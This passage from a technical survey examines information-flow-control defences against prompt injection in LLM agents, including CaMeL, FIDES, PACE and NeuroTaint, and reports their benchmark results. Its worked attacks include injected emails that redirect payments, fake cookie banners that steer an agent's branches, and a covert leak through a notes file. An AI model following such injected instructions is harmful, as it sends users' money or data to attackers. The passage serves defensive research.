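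Under Microsoft's sample rule, if a message comes from an untrusted context and would reach new readers, it is referred to a person along with a list of those readers. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent that can ask its user to endorse data. They left out declassification and preferred approval for each call, because whether to share something private often depends on the situation.

A second model can also take the person's place. Hempel and colleagues send every case their policy can't settle to an "oracle", which can be a person or a model and can't override the policy's refusals. They tested a model as the oracle on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with injections planted in the data. When no attack was present, the version with the oracle completed 85.1% of the tasks, compared with 42.7% for a strict version that refused every unsettled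 case. Attacks succeeded no more often with the oracle, apart from random variation between runs. But the oracle also reads untrusted text, so an attacker can try to manipulate it. In a separate test, an attacker that rewrote its injections over six rounds succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent.

### Explicit and implicit flows

Information can affect an action without appearing in it. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, illustrate this with a two-line program in which *x* is either 0 or 1:

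y := 1
if x = 0 then y := 0

When the program ends, *y* always equals *x*, although no line copies *x* into *y*. This is an *implicit flow*, because the value of *x* determines whether the second assignment runs. In an *explicit flow*, a program copies a value or calculates something from it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) applies this distinction to language models. A flow is explicit if parts of the original data appear in the new data, perhaps in altered form, and implicit if the original data controlled the agent's decision without appearing in the result.

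Suppose the owner tells the assistant to cancel Thursday's lesson if the teacher emails that she is ill. The email then causes the cancellation, even though the cancellation request contains only the time of the lesson. The basic loop handles this correctly because the request inherits the context label regardless of its content. But if a false email says that somebody has already paid the teacher's bill, the assistant may decide not to pay it. It then makes no request, so the software has nothing to check.

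An agent can also reveal a secret by doing nothing. Denning discusses a short program by J. S. Fenton that leaks a confidential value by skipping a step, and she shows that it still leaks when its two halves run as separate processes. An agent could leak a secret this way over two days. On Monday, the household assistant reads the owner's confidential diary. If the owner will be home all week, it writes "home" in a notes file, which makes the file confidential. If the owner will be away, it writes nothing, and the file stays empty and public. On Tuesday, a new run opens the file and, if it is empty, asks the dairy to skip a delivery. The dairy gets that message exactly when the owner is away, even though the second run had read nothing confidential before sending it.

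Costa and colleagues accept leaks of this kind. They prove that their loop can enforce *explicit secrecy*, which means that the exact steps an agent performed would give the same public results if repeated on two sets of stored data that differ only in their confidential parts. The stronger property of *non-interference* also requires that confidential data not affect which steps the agent performs in public view. The notes-file example satisfies explicit secrecy but violates non-interference, because the diary's contents determined which steps happened.

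Enforcing non-interference would be too restrictive for most purposes, because it would more or less forbid an agent from doing anything publicly visible once it had opened anything confidential. More precise analysis can't completely remove this problem. Denning and Denning proved that no general procedure can always tell whether a program could cause a forbidden flow, so a checker that catches every forbidden flow has to reject some harmless programs.

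One remedy from the 1970s was to analyse the program before running it and raise the label of anything that a skipped step could have changed. An ordinary agent has no program to analyse, since it works out its steps as it goes. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) makes the model write a complete plan before any tool runs. A checker then gives every step inside an "if" the label of the condition, whichever branch the agent later takes. No attacks succeeded in the paper's AgentDojo tests, but when no attack was present, turning on the label checks cut the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. Implicit flows caused only part of that loss, which came mainly from plans that passed outside data to sensitive tools, as many legitimate tasks must.

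### When the agent saves something for later

The notes file caused trouble because Tuesday's run began with a clean context label. Starting clean is still sensible, because otherwise an assistant that had once read a newsletter could never again make a payment without asking. But it is safe only if stored data keeps its own labels, so that a run becomes tainted when it opens tainted data.

Girrens and Wang give the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice containing an attacker's account number. On Tuesday, the user says "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". SPA retrieves the account number with its original label, so the number is still untrusted. In tests where later requests reused earlier results, 0.2% of attacks succeeded, and the label checks reduced task completion from 62.5% to 35.3%.

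Hempel and colleagues are stricter about what the agent writes. Any location it writes to gets the merged labels of everything it has read so far. *AgentLoupe* (2026) works inside the operating system, where a file keeps the label of the program that wrote it and passes that label to any program that opens it. Each independent prompt starts a new chain, which keeps labels from spreading to everything. But a session that loads a poisoned instruction file still picks up the file's label.

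### A combined label for the four payments

An action could carry both kinds of label as a pair, (initiator, integrity). The join would apply only to the integrity label, because the possible initiators (a person, a schedule or an agent) have no natural order. For a scheduled action, the initiator label would also name the job's creator.

| Payment | Combined label | Trusted-action policy |
|---|---|---|
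| Requested | (person, trusted) | Allows it |
| Scheduled | (schedule created by a person, trusted) | Allows it |
| Self-started | (agent, trusted) | Allows it |
| Emailed-account | (person, untrusted) | Blocks it or asks the owner |

The trusted-action policy uses only the integrity half of the label, so it allows the self-started payment. The owner could use the initiator half to add a rule that the assistant must ask before making any payment it started itself. The table covers runs in which the assistant read only what it needed. If it had also read a stranger's invitation while checking the calendar, the self-started payment would be labeled (agent, untrusted), and both rules would stop it.

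The label on the scheduled payment follows from the rules for stored data. A scheduled job is data that a tool wrote to storage, so it should keep the join of two labels: the label of the context in which somebody decided to create it, and the label of the instructions and values stored in it. Both are necessary because the assistant might create a job in response to an email but use a saved account number, or the owner might create a job by hand but paste in an account number from an email.

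When the timer fires, the action's integrity label is

L(creation) ⊔ L(stored data) ⊔ L(timer) ⊔ L(anything read during the run).

The timer's signal comes from the machine's own clock, so its label is "trusted", the least restrictive one. Joining "trusted" to any label leaves that label unchanged, so a scheduled job keeps the labels of its creator and its stored data, however long it waits. Anything the job reads when it runs can only make it less trusted. If the assistant creates the monthly job by itself and copies the account number from an email, every payment is labeled (schedule created by the agent, untrusted) until somebody endorses the number.

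Software can easily mislabel a scheduled prompt as trusted. Costa and colleagues' loop trusts the opening user message by default, and both OpenClaw and Hermes deliver some timed prompts as user messages. A product that did both would treat the text of a tainted job as trusted the first time the timer fired.

Parts of the rule already exist in other designs. Maloyan and Namiot tag each piece of data with the channel, person and device it came from, combine the tags by union and check them when the agent creates a scheduled job. In a small test that used stand-ins for parts of OpenClaw's code, the check allowed a job that came only from the owner and blocked one that an email had contributed to. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats authority similarly: the owner signs a standing permission with a limited scope and an expiry date, and each scheduled run gets a short-lived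 permission derived from it, so the schedule itself grants no authority.

The combined label is only an illustration, and no published system appears to have tested it. The closest tested design is probably *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), which keeps the source of an action's authority separate from the source of the information behind it. AIRGuard records who granted a permission, what it covers and when it expires, and it doesn't let web pages or tool results grant permissions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, it cut the success rate of attacks on a benchmark from 36.3% to 5.5%. The separation may explain only part of this improvement, because AIRGuard also simulates the effects of risky actions and checks for suspicious sequences of actions.

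Two other systems make related distinctions. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) records which tool result suggested an action separately from what the user authorised. A suggestion can trigger a review but never grant permission. *DelegateGuard* (2026) checks which agent proposed an action together with the labels on the data it would move. It also records the channel that influenced the action, but only for later audit. None of these designs seems to record whether a person, a schedule or the agent started an action, so nobody has measured how much that information would add to an integrity check.

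## How can an agent use untrusted material and still be allowed to act?

With a simple context label, one email from a stranger holds up every later action that requires a trusted context, even a payment the email didn't influence. This is *over-tainting*, where data and actions carry an untrusted label even though the untrusted material didn't affect them. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, call the gradual build-up of these labels "label creep".

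Policy checks can stop an agent from doing most of its job. Costa and colleagues ran the basic labelled loop on AgentDojo's simulated tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o and no attacker present. Turning on the policy checks cut the share of banking tasks it completed from 98.8% to 37.5%, and of tasks in the messaging app Slack from 93.3% to 20.0%. In tests reported in *Ghost in the Agent*, *FIDES*, the more elaborate agent they built next, still raised a false alarm in 94 of 140 scenarios in which the data had not propagated.

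### Hiding the email from the planner

The main remedy is to let the model that chooses an agent's actions use untrusted text without reading it. The idea goes back to a 2023 blog post by the software developer Simon Willison, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, which splits an assistant into two language models and ordinary software called the controller. The *planner* model chooses the next tool call and reads only trusted text, such as the user's request. The *quarantined model* reads untrusted text but has no tools. The controller runs the tools and stores untrusted results in variables, showing the planner only the variables' names, such as $VAR1.

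With label checks added, the emailed-account payment would go like this:

1. The owner asks the assistant to pay the piano teacher £120 using the bank details she has emailed. The planner reads this request.
2. The planner asks for the teacher's latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and tells the planner only that $VAR1 now exists.
3. The planner asks the quarantined model to find the account number in $VAR1 and to answer in the format of an account number. The controller stores the answer as $VAR2.
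4. The planner requests a payment of £120 to $VAR2.
5. The controller fills in the number, checks the labels on the payment, and then pays, refuses or asks the owner.

If the email also contained an instruction to forward the owner's last fifty messages, the planner would never receive it. The quarantined model might follow the instruction, but that model can't send anything, and the controller would reject any output that wasn't an account number.

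But a thief's account number would also fit the format. Willison's original pattern had no defence against this, which he acknowledged two years later after researchers pointed out the flaw. In their example, a user asks the agent to send Bob a document using the email address in some meeting notes, and an attacker who can edit the notes could change the address. The variables therefore need labels too. Girrens and Wang give the quarantined model's answer the combined labels of all its inputs, so passing an email through that model can't make its contents trusted.

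In step 5, $VAR2 is untrusted, so the owner still has to approve this payment under a policy that requires a trusted account number. But hiding the email keeps the decision to pay and the £120 trusted, so the controller can ask about the account number alone. Afterwards the assistant can use the saved payee list to pay the window cleaner without asking, which the basic loop wouldn't have allowed.

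Other payments need a different split between trusted and untrusted arguments. In an example from *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the user wants an invoice paid to account B, but a line in the invoice redirects the money to account C. *PROVISO* lets the invoice supply the amount but requires the recipient to come from the user. That would stop the redirected payment, though a dishonest supplier could still inflate the bill.

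Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the planner undoes the protection.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Two systems published in 2025 combined hidden variables with labels. *CaMeL*, from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, has the planner write a complete program before any tool runs. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that the program uses a restricted form of Python because models already write Python well. For the piano teacher, the program's three main lines would fetch the email, have the quarantined model extract the account number, and make the payment.

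A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks which values came from which others. Each value carries what CaMeL calls capabilities. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes these as records of the value's sources and of who may read it, which serve much the same purpose as integrity and confidentiality labels. Before each tool call, a policy written as a short piece of code checks the arguments' capabilities and allows or denies the call.

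CaMeL's designers reported that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, but they did not consider prompt injection solved. Someone must write the policies and keep them up to date, and users get tired of approving exceptions. Willison was enthusiastic about the design but nervous about asking ordinary users to think about security policies, because he found them difficult himself.

FIDES, from Microsoft, keeps the ordinary loop in which the planner chooses one tool call at a time. It hides a value from the planner only if showing it would make the context label more restrictive. In a list of bank transactions, the planner might see the amounts and dates but get a variable in place of the text each payer typed.

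The FIDES planner can also open a variable. The contents then join the conversation and taint the context, as if the software had never hidden them. CaMeL's planner can't do this because it finishes writing the program before any data arrives. A FIDES agent can therefore react to unexpected content in an email, though it may lose permission to act on it. A CaMeL agent keeps its permissions but can't do anything the program didn't provide for.

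Costa and colleagues also describe a way to open a variable at less risk. The planner can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a fixed list, and the label then records the type of answer as well as where it came from. The types have an order based on how much information each can carry:

yes/no ⊑ fixed list ⊑ free text

A hostile email can make a yes/no answer false, but the answer has no room for an instruction. A policy may therefore let a consequential action depend on such an answer but not on free text from the same email. This amounts to a small, automatic endorsement. Willison's pattern had a similar exception for answers that the controller can check against a fixed set of categories.

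### When the next step depends on the email

How well hiding works depends on the task. A task is *data-independent* if one fixed sequence of tool calls completes it whatever the data contains, and *data-dependent* if different data requires different steps. If S(d) is the set of action sequences that complete the task when the stored data is *d*, a task is data-independent when at least one sequence belongs to every S(d):

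⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all possible *d*.

Sending the top three emails to a colleague is data-independent. The steps are always to fetch the emails and send them, so the planner doesn't need to see their contents. If the colleague wants a summary, the task is still data-independent, but the quarantined model has to write the summary. Checking the emails for a meeting request and adding any meeting to the calendar is data-dependent, because whether the planner should create an event or stop depends on what the emails contain.

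A planner that can't learn anything about the emails can't make that choice. A FIDES planner can ask the quarantined model whether there is a request, read the yes/no answer, and then have the details extracted into a variable that it passes to the calendar. A CaMeL planner can write an "if" statement that covers both outcomes in advance. With either method, a stranger can get a false appointment into the calendar by inventing a meeting, but can't make the agent do something unrelated.

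Some tasks have no short list of possible outcomes. Several of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, so the untrusted text determines what the agent should do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that agents may have legitimate reasons to follow outside documentation. Somebody then has to endorse the document or approve the resulting actions. Gregory and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after varying the number, types and connections of agents in a simulator. Better designs reduced the loss of useful work but couldn't eliminate it, so the agents still needed a way to relax labels deliberately.

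### What FIDES gained and lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, averaging the results over five runs. To test security, they paired each task with every attack in the same simulated environment. AgentDojo has no labels, so they labelled a field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The labels therefore fitted the attacks unusually well, and a company setting up a real agent wouldn't know in advance which fields attackers would use.

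With policy checks off, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic loop and 21 against FIDES. *Tool Filter*, a defence in which the model discards the tools it doesn't expect to need, let 20 through. With checks on, no attack succeeded against FIDES or the basic loop, after the researchers excluded cases they judged harmless or wrongly scored. The checks were enough to stop these attacks, and hiding helped mainly by letting the agent complete more tasks while the checks were on.

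The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

| Environment | Data-dependent tasks | Basic loop, checks off | Basic loop, checks on | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

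With checks on, FIDES completed an average of 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic loop across the four environments. With o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, the advantage was 16 points. But FIDES with checks completed fewer tasks than the basic loop without them. With GPT-4o, the averages were 50% and 84%, respectively.

Part of that loss came from GPT-4o confusing variable names and often failing to call the quarantined model when it should have. With checks off for both agents, FIDES did 23.7 points worse than the basic loop with GPT-4o but only 6.3 points worse with o1. With checks on, the basic loop beat FIDES only in the Travel environment, because many tools there were allowed to run in an untrusted context, so hiding data added work and brought little benefit.

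The tested version of FIDES left out the restricted answer types, which Costa and colleagues considered unnecessary for most of the benchmark. The results therefore don't show how well yes/no answers would work for data-dependent tasks. In one such task, the agent was supposed to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It saw a large amount, guessed that the transaction was suspicious and changed the password without opening the hidden description. AgentDojo still counted this as a success, and the agent violated no policy.

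### CaMeL on newer models

GPT-4o and o1 are now old models, and later tests suggest that stronger planners lose less performance when they can't see the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL with five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial equipment tasks that a lead agent divides among four specialists. CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the planner had committed to a program before seeing any data. In some runs, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the lead agent's program used it as if it were the data requested.

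The security tests used a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, but nearly all of that improvement came from the older models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 1.5% of cases against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, so the benchmark could show little or no added protection for those two models. It also uses fixed attacks, which are an easier test than attackers who adapt to the defence.

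The attacks that still succeeded exploited instructions passed from one agent to another. Suppose a mail agent summarises an email, and a lead agent puts the summary into a written request to the payment agent. Even if each agent runs CaMeL correctly, the payment agent's planner treats the whole request as coming from its user, including any instruction the summary repeated from the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and variables separately and having the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attacks succeeded after that, but the change lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points.

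A plan written in advance can also be checked before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues convert a CaMeL program into a map of every path it could take and test the map against rules, one of which forbids sending money when the recipient or the amount is tainted. The checker would catch the payment to the emailed account under that rule before the assistant searched the inbox. It returns an example of a path that breaks the rule, which the planner can use to repair the program. The map simplifies loops, so the checker may also reject some safe programs.

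*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. These agents seem like the worst case for it, since they normally decide on each click after seeing the result of the last one. In the paper, a planner writes the whole program without seeing the screen. The program queries a quarantined model about things such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and has a branch for each answer. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo.

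With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen, the protected agent completed 57% of the 109 tasks that it could do unprotected. This counts tasks completed in any of five attempts. On the first attempt, it completed 28%. A version based on FIDES did about as well as the CaMeL version in tests with a smaller model, but it used 29.6 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as an unprotected agent, compared with 1.88 times for the CaMeL version. The FIDES version used more because it called the planner again at every step, with the full history each time.

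The program prevents an advertisement from adding new actions, but a fake cookie banner can still get the agent to click a link to the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, because the attacker chooses among branches that the planner wrote. Labels are hard to use against it because a click specifies only a position on the screen. A policy can check the recipient of a payment, but checking a click would also require information about what is at that position.

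### A disposable copy of the agent

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what an agent can do after a check fails. Reading more can't remove a taint, so the system returns possible remedies with each refusal. The agent may be able to complete a missing step, get permission for that exact call, or run the data through an approved cleaning tool. It can also do the risky reading in a separate branch.

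A branch is a temporary copy of the agent that starts with the same conversation and labels. Before the branch reads anything untrusted, the main agent fixes the form of the answer it will accept. For example, the household assistant could send a branch to search the inbox for bills and allow it to return only a name from the saved payee list and a whole number of pounds up to 200. The branch becomes tainted as it reads. When it finishes, the software checks that its answer has the required form, passes the answer to the main agent and discards the rest of the branch's conversation. This resembles asking a quarantined model, except that the branch is an agent with tools, and discarding its conversation does not undo anything it did outside it, such as sending an email.

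The form excludes free text, so an injected instruction can't get back to the main agent. But a hostile email could still make the branch report a false £200 bill from the piano teacher. Kravchenko and colleagues point out that checking an answer against the form doesn't make it true. Such answers remain untrusted unless whoever sets up the system decides to treat them as trusted.

The researchers who tested APPA left out AgentDojo, partly because current models already resist its attacks and partly because its tasks end too soon to show whether an agent can still work after reading something untrusted. One of the two benchmarks they used instead, Bench-Corp, has 20 longer office scenarios designed to make restrictions accumulate. With three 2026 models, APPA completed 88% to 90% of the runs, and none of the attacks succeeded in 600 runs. For one of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna, completion fell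 from 88% to 35% when the researchers removed the suggested remedies, and to 56.5% when they removed the branches instead. Attacks still failed in both cases, so these features account for much of the work the agent completed, which fits the pattern in the FIDES results.

Two setups based on FIDES completed only 36% to 46% of the Bench-Corp runs, and attacks succeeded in 26% to 35%. This is weak evidence against FIDES itself, because the policies in those setups left out several rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as exact recipients and the order of steps. On the other benchmark, AgentThreatBench, APPA completed only 71 of 150 runs involving the agent's memory under ordinary prompts, while one of the FIDES setups completed all 150. That setup had no check between the agent's memory and its answers to the user. When the researchers changed the prompts to encourage the models to follow embedded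 instructions, 103 of 150 memory attacks succeeded against it.

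## Can software work out what actually influenced an action?

Under the strict rule, once the model has read an email, every later action inherits the email's label, whether or not the email affected that action. This is *assumed influence*. The alternative is *estimated influence*, where a test picks out the inputs that seem to have shaped an action, and the action gets the combined label of only those inputs.

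Suppose the household assistant reads a shop's newsletter and then makes the requested payment to the piano teacher's saved account. If a test correctly found no link to the newsletter, the payment would stay trusted and the owner wouldn't have to approve it. But if the test finds a link that isn't there, the owner has to approve the payment unnecessarily, and if it misses a real one, a payment influenced by an outsider goes out labeled as trusted. The strict rule can't miss a link as long as data is labeled correctly when it enters. An estimate replaces that guarantee with an error rate measured on other actions.

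### How often the strict rule is wrong

In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied single calls to a language model in programs from 2,103 families of open-source repositories. Each program fills the gaps in a prompt template with values such as a user's question or a retrieved document. Between 12% and 14% of these values had no visible effect on the output, so the strict rule is right about most inputs in this setting. An agent's context probably contains more irrelevant material than a template written for one purpose, so an estimate of influence could exclude more of it.

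Sightline looks for evidence of influence in the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier piece of text contributes as the model writes the next one. Xu and colleagues proved that, to a first approximation, a value can't affect the output of a standard transformer unless some chain of attention connects the two. But models also attend to a lot of text they don't use, and weak attention can still determine an output. Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate that the model used the text, then sets its threshold to miss about 1% of real influences. At that setting, it removed between 43.9% and 65.6% of the false links, depending on the model. When the researchers added it to an agent with information flow control, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels and let no attack through.

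The 1% miss rate is an average, and it holds only if new calls resemble the ones used to set the threshold. An attacker would look for the exceptions, so the rate doesn't mean that 1% of attacks succeed.

Sightline did better than two tests that are more obvious. One removes an input and checks whether the output changes. If two emails contain the same instruction, the model can still follow one when the other is removed, so neither seems to matter. On duplicated content like this, removal scored between 54.0 and 68.8 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, while Sightline scored at least 99.0. The other test measures how much small changes to an input would affect the model's prediction of the next word. When the model is almost certain of that word, small changes have little effect, even if the input is why it is certain.

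### Three ways an email can matter

*Ghost in the Agent* presents NeuroTaint, an auditing tool that needs only the agent's logs, including its written reasoning. It looks for three kinds of flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool call. The first two, *explicit content propagation* and *implicit control influence*, are the explicit and implicit flows described earlier. Reworded content counts as explicit if the source's meaning reaches the call's arguments. In the third, *asynchronous provenance reuse*, the source and the call belong to different sessions, or the information passes through stored memory before reaching the call.

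To find reworded or copied content, NeuroTaint makes four comparisons, starting with the one that needs the least computation. First, it plants a unique code in the source where possible and looks for it in the arguments. Second, it looks for shared stretches of text. Third, it converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how close they are. Finally, it repeats the third comparison on small chunks of the source, because one hostile sentence barely changes the overall meaning of a long web page.

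If nothing matches, NeuroTaint gives a language model the agent's history and a second version in which neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", replaces the source. It then has the model predict whether the agent would still have made the same call. The answer is therefore one model's prediction about another, and the same model supplies the confidence score. NeuroTaint replaces only one source at a time, so an attacker who sent the same instruction in two emails might escape this check, for the reason Xu and colleagues identified.

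When an agent stores a note in memory, NeuroTaint saves the source's label with the note and restores it when the agent retrieves the note. It raises an alarm only if one of the other tests connects the note to a later action.

The test set, TaintBench, has 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted content influences a sensitive call in half of them. The other half also contain untrusted content and a sensitive call, but the content doesn't influence the call. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and the baseline was a detector based on FIDES.

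| Scenarios | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by the FIDES baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit content, one session | 130 | 122 | 86 |
| Implicit control | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| No influence (false alarms) | 200 | 16 | 106 |

We can infer little from the gap about FIDES as Costa and colleagues built it. The baseline treated a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool as evidence of influence. It flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. A plain context label would have caught every flow from a labelled source within a session, but it would also have flagged the harmless cases. NeuroTaint's designers also built the benchmark, whose categories match NeuroTaint's stages of detection. The two detectors were practically tied on InjecAgent, an existing benchmark of injected tool results.

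NeuroTaint also raised false alarms in all 14 scenarios where the agent's output shared a topic with the untrusted source but didn't draw on it. The sample is small, but such false alarms could matter in practice because an assistant that handles email spends much of its time writing about the same subjects as the emails it reads.

NeuroTaint examines runs after they finish, so attack success rate and loss of utility do not apply to it. It could show the owner that an email had influenced a payment, but only after the payment was made. It may be more useful for choosing what to review. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed only the 203 scenarios that NeuroTaint had flagged, it marked 179 of the 200 real flows as unsafe and raised no false alarms.

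### Matching each argument to a known value

A check before the action has to work faster and with less evidence. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracks each argument of a call separately. When the agent proposes a call, PACE freezes its arguments and compares them with a record of the values that have already appeared in the run. For example, if the account number in a payment matches one from an email, PACE links the payment to that email. If nothing matches, it records the argument as new.

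PACE then looks for the set of links with the lowest total weight that it can cut so that no recorded path leads from untrusted or secret data to a harmful effect. It can't change earlier calls, so it can cut only links in the pending call. It has to cut off every argument that such data reaches, or block the call.

PACE separately checks whether the user's request authorises the action. It works out permissions from that request alone, covering details such as the recipient, the budget and how long the permission lasts, and nothing the model writes can widen them. In the tested version, this check can restore a call that the provenance check blocked. The restored call is still authorised, but restoring it also lets untrusted content influence the action again. The main proofs therefore apply to a stricter version than the one tested.

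Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three models and compared it with CaMeL, FIDES and other defences. The table shows the AgentDojo results for the most effective group of attacks in each case.

| Model | Attack success: none / CaMeL / PACE | Tasks completed: none / CaMeL / PACE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% / 0.3% / 0.0% | 62.6% / 35.1% / 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% / 28.1% / 5.1% | 75.7% / 60.0% / 75.3% |
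| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100.0% / 36.1% / 8.1% | 73.8% / 57.0% / 72.1% |

CaMeL did far worse here than in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, where almost no attacks succeeded against it. Picking the worst group of attacks may explain part of the difference, but the difference is still a reason to be cautious about the comparison.

PACE's low attack rates also depend less on provenance than its name suggests. Li and colleagues switched its parts on and off in 1,167 cases with the Qwen model. On the AgentDojo cases, the provenance check alone stopped every attack but cut task completion from 76.8% to 13.6%. The authority check alone also stopped every attack, and the agent completed 64.6% of tasks, compared with 67.2% under the full system. On PASB, a benchmark for personal agents, attacks succeeded 41.4% of the time without a defence, 31.0% with the provenance check alone and never with the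 authority check alone.

On AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, the provenance check proposed a cut in 5,842 of 6,647 guarded calls. The agent still got work done because the authority check restored many of them. The full system halved task completion on the AgentDyn cases in this smaller study, from 66.7% to 33.3%, although the loss on the whole benchmark was under three points. Argument-level tracking is more precise than a context label, but useful work often puts outside data into arguments, and knowing that an argument came from outside doesn't show whether the user wanted it there.

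### Comparing an action with past runs

Another approach is to learn what an agent's normal actions look like. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns each run into a graph linking every argument to the request or tool result it came from. The model running the agent supplies these links, following extra instructions to name the sources of every argument and say whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The software removes this information before the tool runs.

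Agent-Sentry then makes up to three checks. A classifier trained on past runs uses 17 features of the graph, such as how many sensitive arguments came from untrusted tools, to decide whether to allow the call, block it or pass it on. For unclear cases, the software checks that recipients, account numbers and similar values match a list from earlier harmless runs and came from a trusted source. Calls that are still unclear go to a language model, which assesses whether they fit the user's request. A simpler version replaces the classifier with rules built from eleven hand-written tests.

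The researchers generated 5,380 runs to train and test the system because existing benchmarks were too small. On runs held back from training, the classifier version blocked 96.8% of attacks that had succeeded without it and allowed 96.4% of harmless runs. Results on the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks depended heavily on what was in the system's training data.

| System, on AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Successful attacks blocked | Harmless runs allowed |
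|---|---|---|
| Classifier, trained only on the generated runs | 90.9% | 64.4% |
| Rules, fitted only to the generated runs | 95.0% | 79.1% |
| Rules, fitted and tested on the same runs | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| Progent (written permission rules) | 88.4% | 93.7% |
| CaMeL | 99.3% | 31.0% |

Sequeira and colleagues use the third row's figures in their summary. They defend the comparison by arguing that Progent's and CaMeL's policies also draw on full knowledge of the test environment. But a new user's requests won't already be in the data, so the first two rows are a better guide to how the system would perform for that user. Many of the benchmark's tasks give the payee or the amount in a file instead of in the request, and a system trained on requests that name at least one such detail classed this as suspicious.

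The judge model did nearly as well by itself on the generated runs, blocking 95.4% of attacks and allowing 98.0% of harmless runs. The graph's main benefits are speed and less exposure to hostile text. The full system consults the judge on 3.1% of decisions, adding about 0.07 seconds to a run instead of 2.4. With an untuned prompt, the judge alone blocked 75.5% of attacks.

### Choosing between two actions

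Even a perfect account of what influenced an action wouldn't show that the action was justified. Wang and colleagues point out that a false memory can cause an action without providing any support for it. Yan and colleagues built PROVISO around a rule that addresses both influence and justification. The user or the deployment must authorise the operation and its target, while outside material may help supply the other details.

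PROVISO uses a small neural network instead of applying this rule directly. It first converts the request, the outside material and the proposed action into numerical representations, each tagged with its role, so the same sentence is represented differently when it comes from the user than when it comes from a web page. The network then compares the proposed action with an alternative, often a refusal, and picks the one it predicts will turn out better. For the invoice that redirects a payment, the alternative could be paying the account the user named. Yan and colleagues train the network separately for each use, on examples where they know which choice was safe and useful.

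PROVISO was tested on four tasks: spotting malicious add-ons, refusing harmful requests, stopping unsafe tool calls and resisting prompt injection on AgentDojo. The main measure for add-ons and tool calls was F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real problems found. PROVISO's F1 beat the best baseline's by 13.84 points on the add-ons in SkillsBench and by 7.07 points on the tool calls in ToolSafe. These scores can't be converted into an attack success rate or a loss of utility. No baseline beat PROVISO on both security and utility in any of the four tasks, but some may have beaten it on one of the two.

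In the AgentDojo test, PROVISO tried two complete runs in a copy of the environment, then chose between them. A household assistant would need a realistic copy of the owner's bank to do the same. PROVISO also doesn't list the inputs that mattered, so the owner has less to check than with a label.

### An attacker's sentence in the agent's own words

Suppose the owner asks the assistant to catch up on email and then write to the piano teacher about Thursday. One email, sent by an attacker posing as the music school, contains the sentence "Families should notify their teachers that tuition is no longer required." The assistant writes to the teacher, "We've decided to stop, so please don't come this week." The address comes from the owner's contacts, but the attacker's sentence influenced the message body, even though the message repeats none of its wording.

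| Method | Would it connect the message to the email? |
|---|---|
| Context label | Yes, along with everything else the assistant does after reading the email |
| Sightline | Probably, since rewording counts as influence in its training examples |
| NeuroTaint | Probably, but only after the message has gone |
| PACE | Probably not, because the new wording matches no recorded value |
| Agent-Sentry | Only if the model names the email as a source |
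| PROVISO | It can take the email into account but doesn't identify it as the source |

NeuroTaint's results suggest that software can often, but not always, follow meaning through rewording. It found 35 of the 42 TaintBench flows in which content was reworded several times. Across the whole benchmark, most of its misses involved links weakened by repeated rewording or storage.

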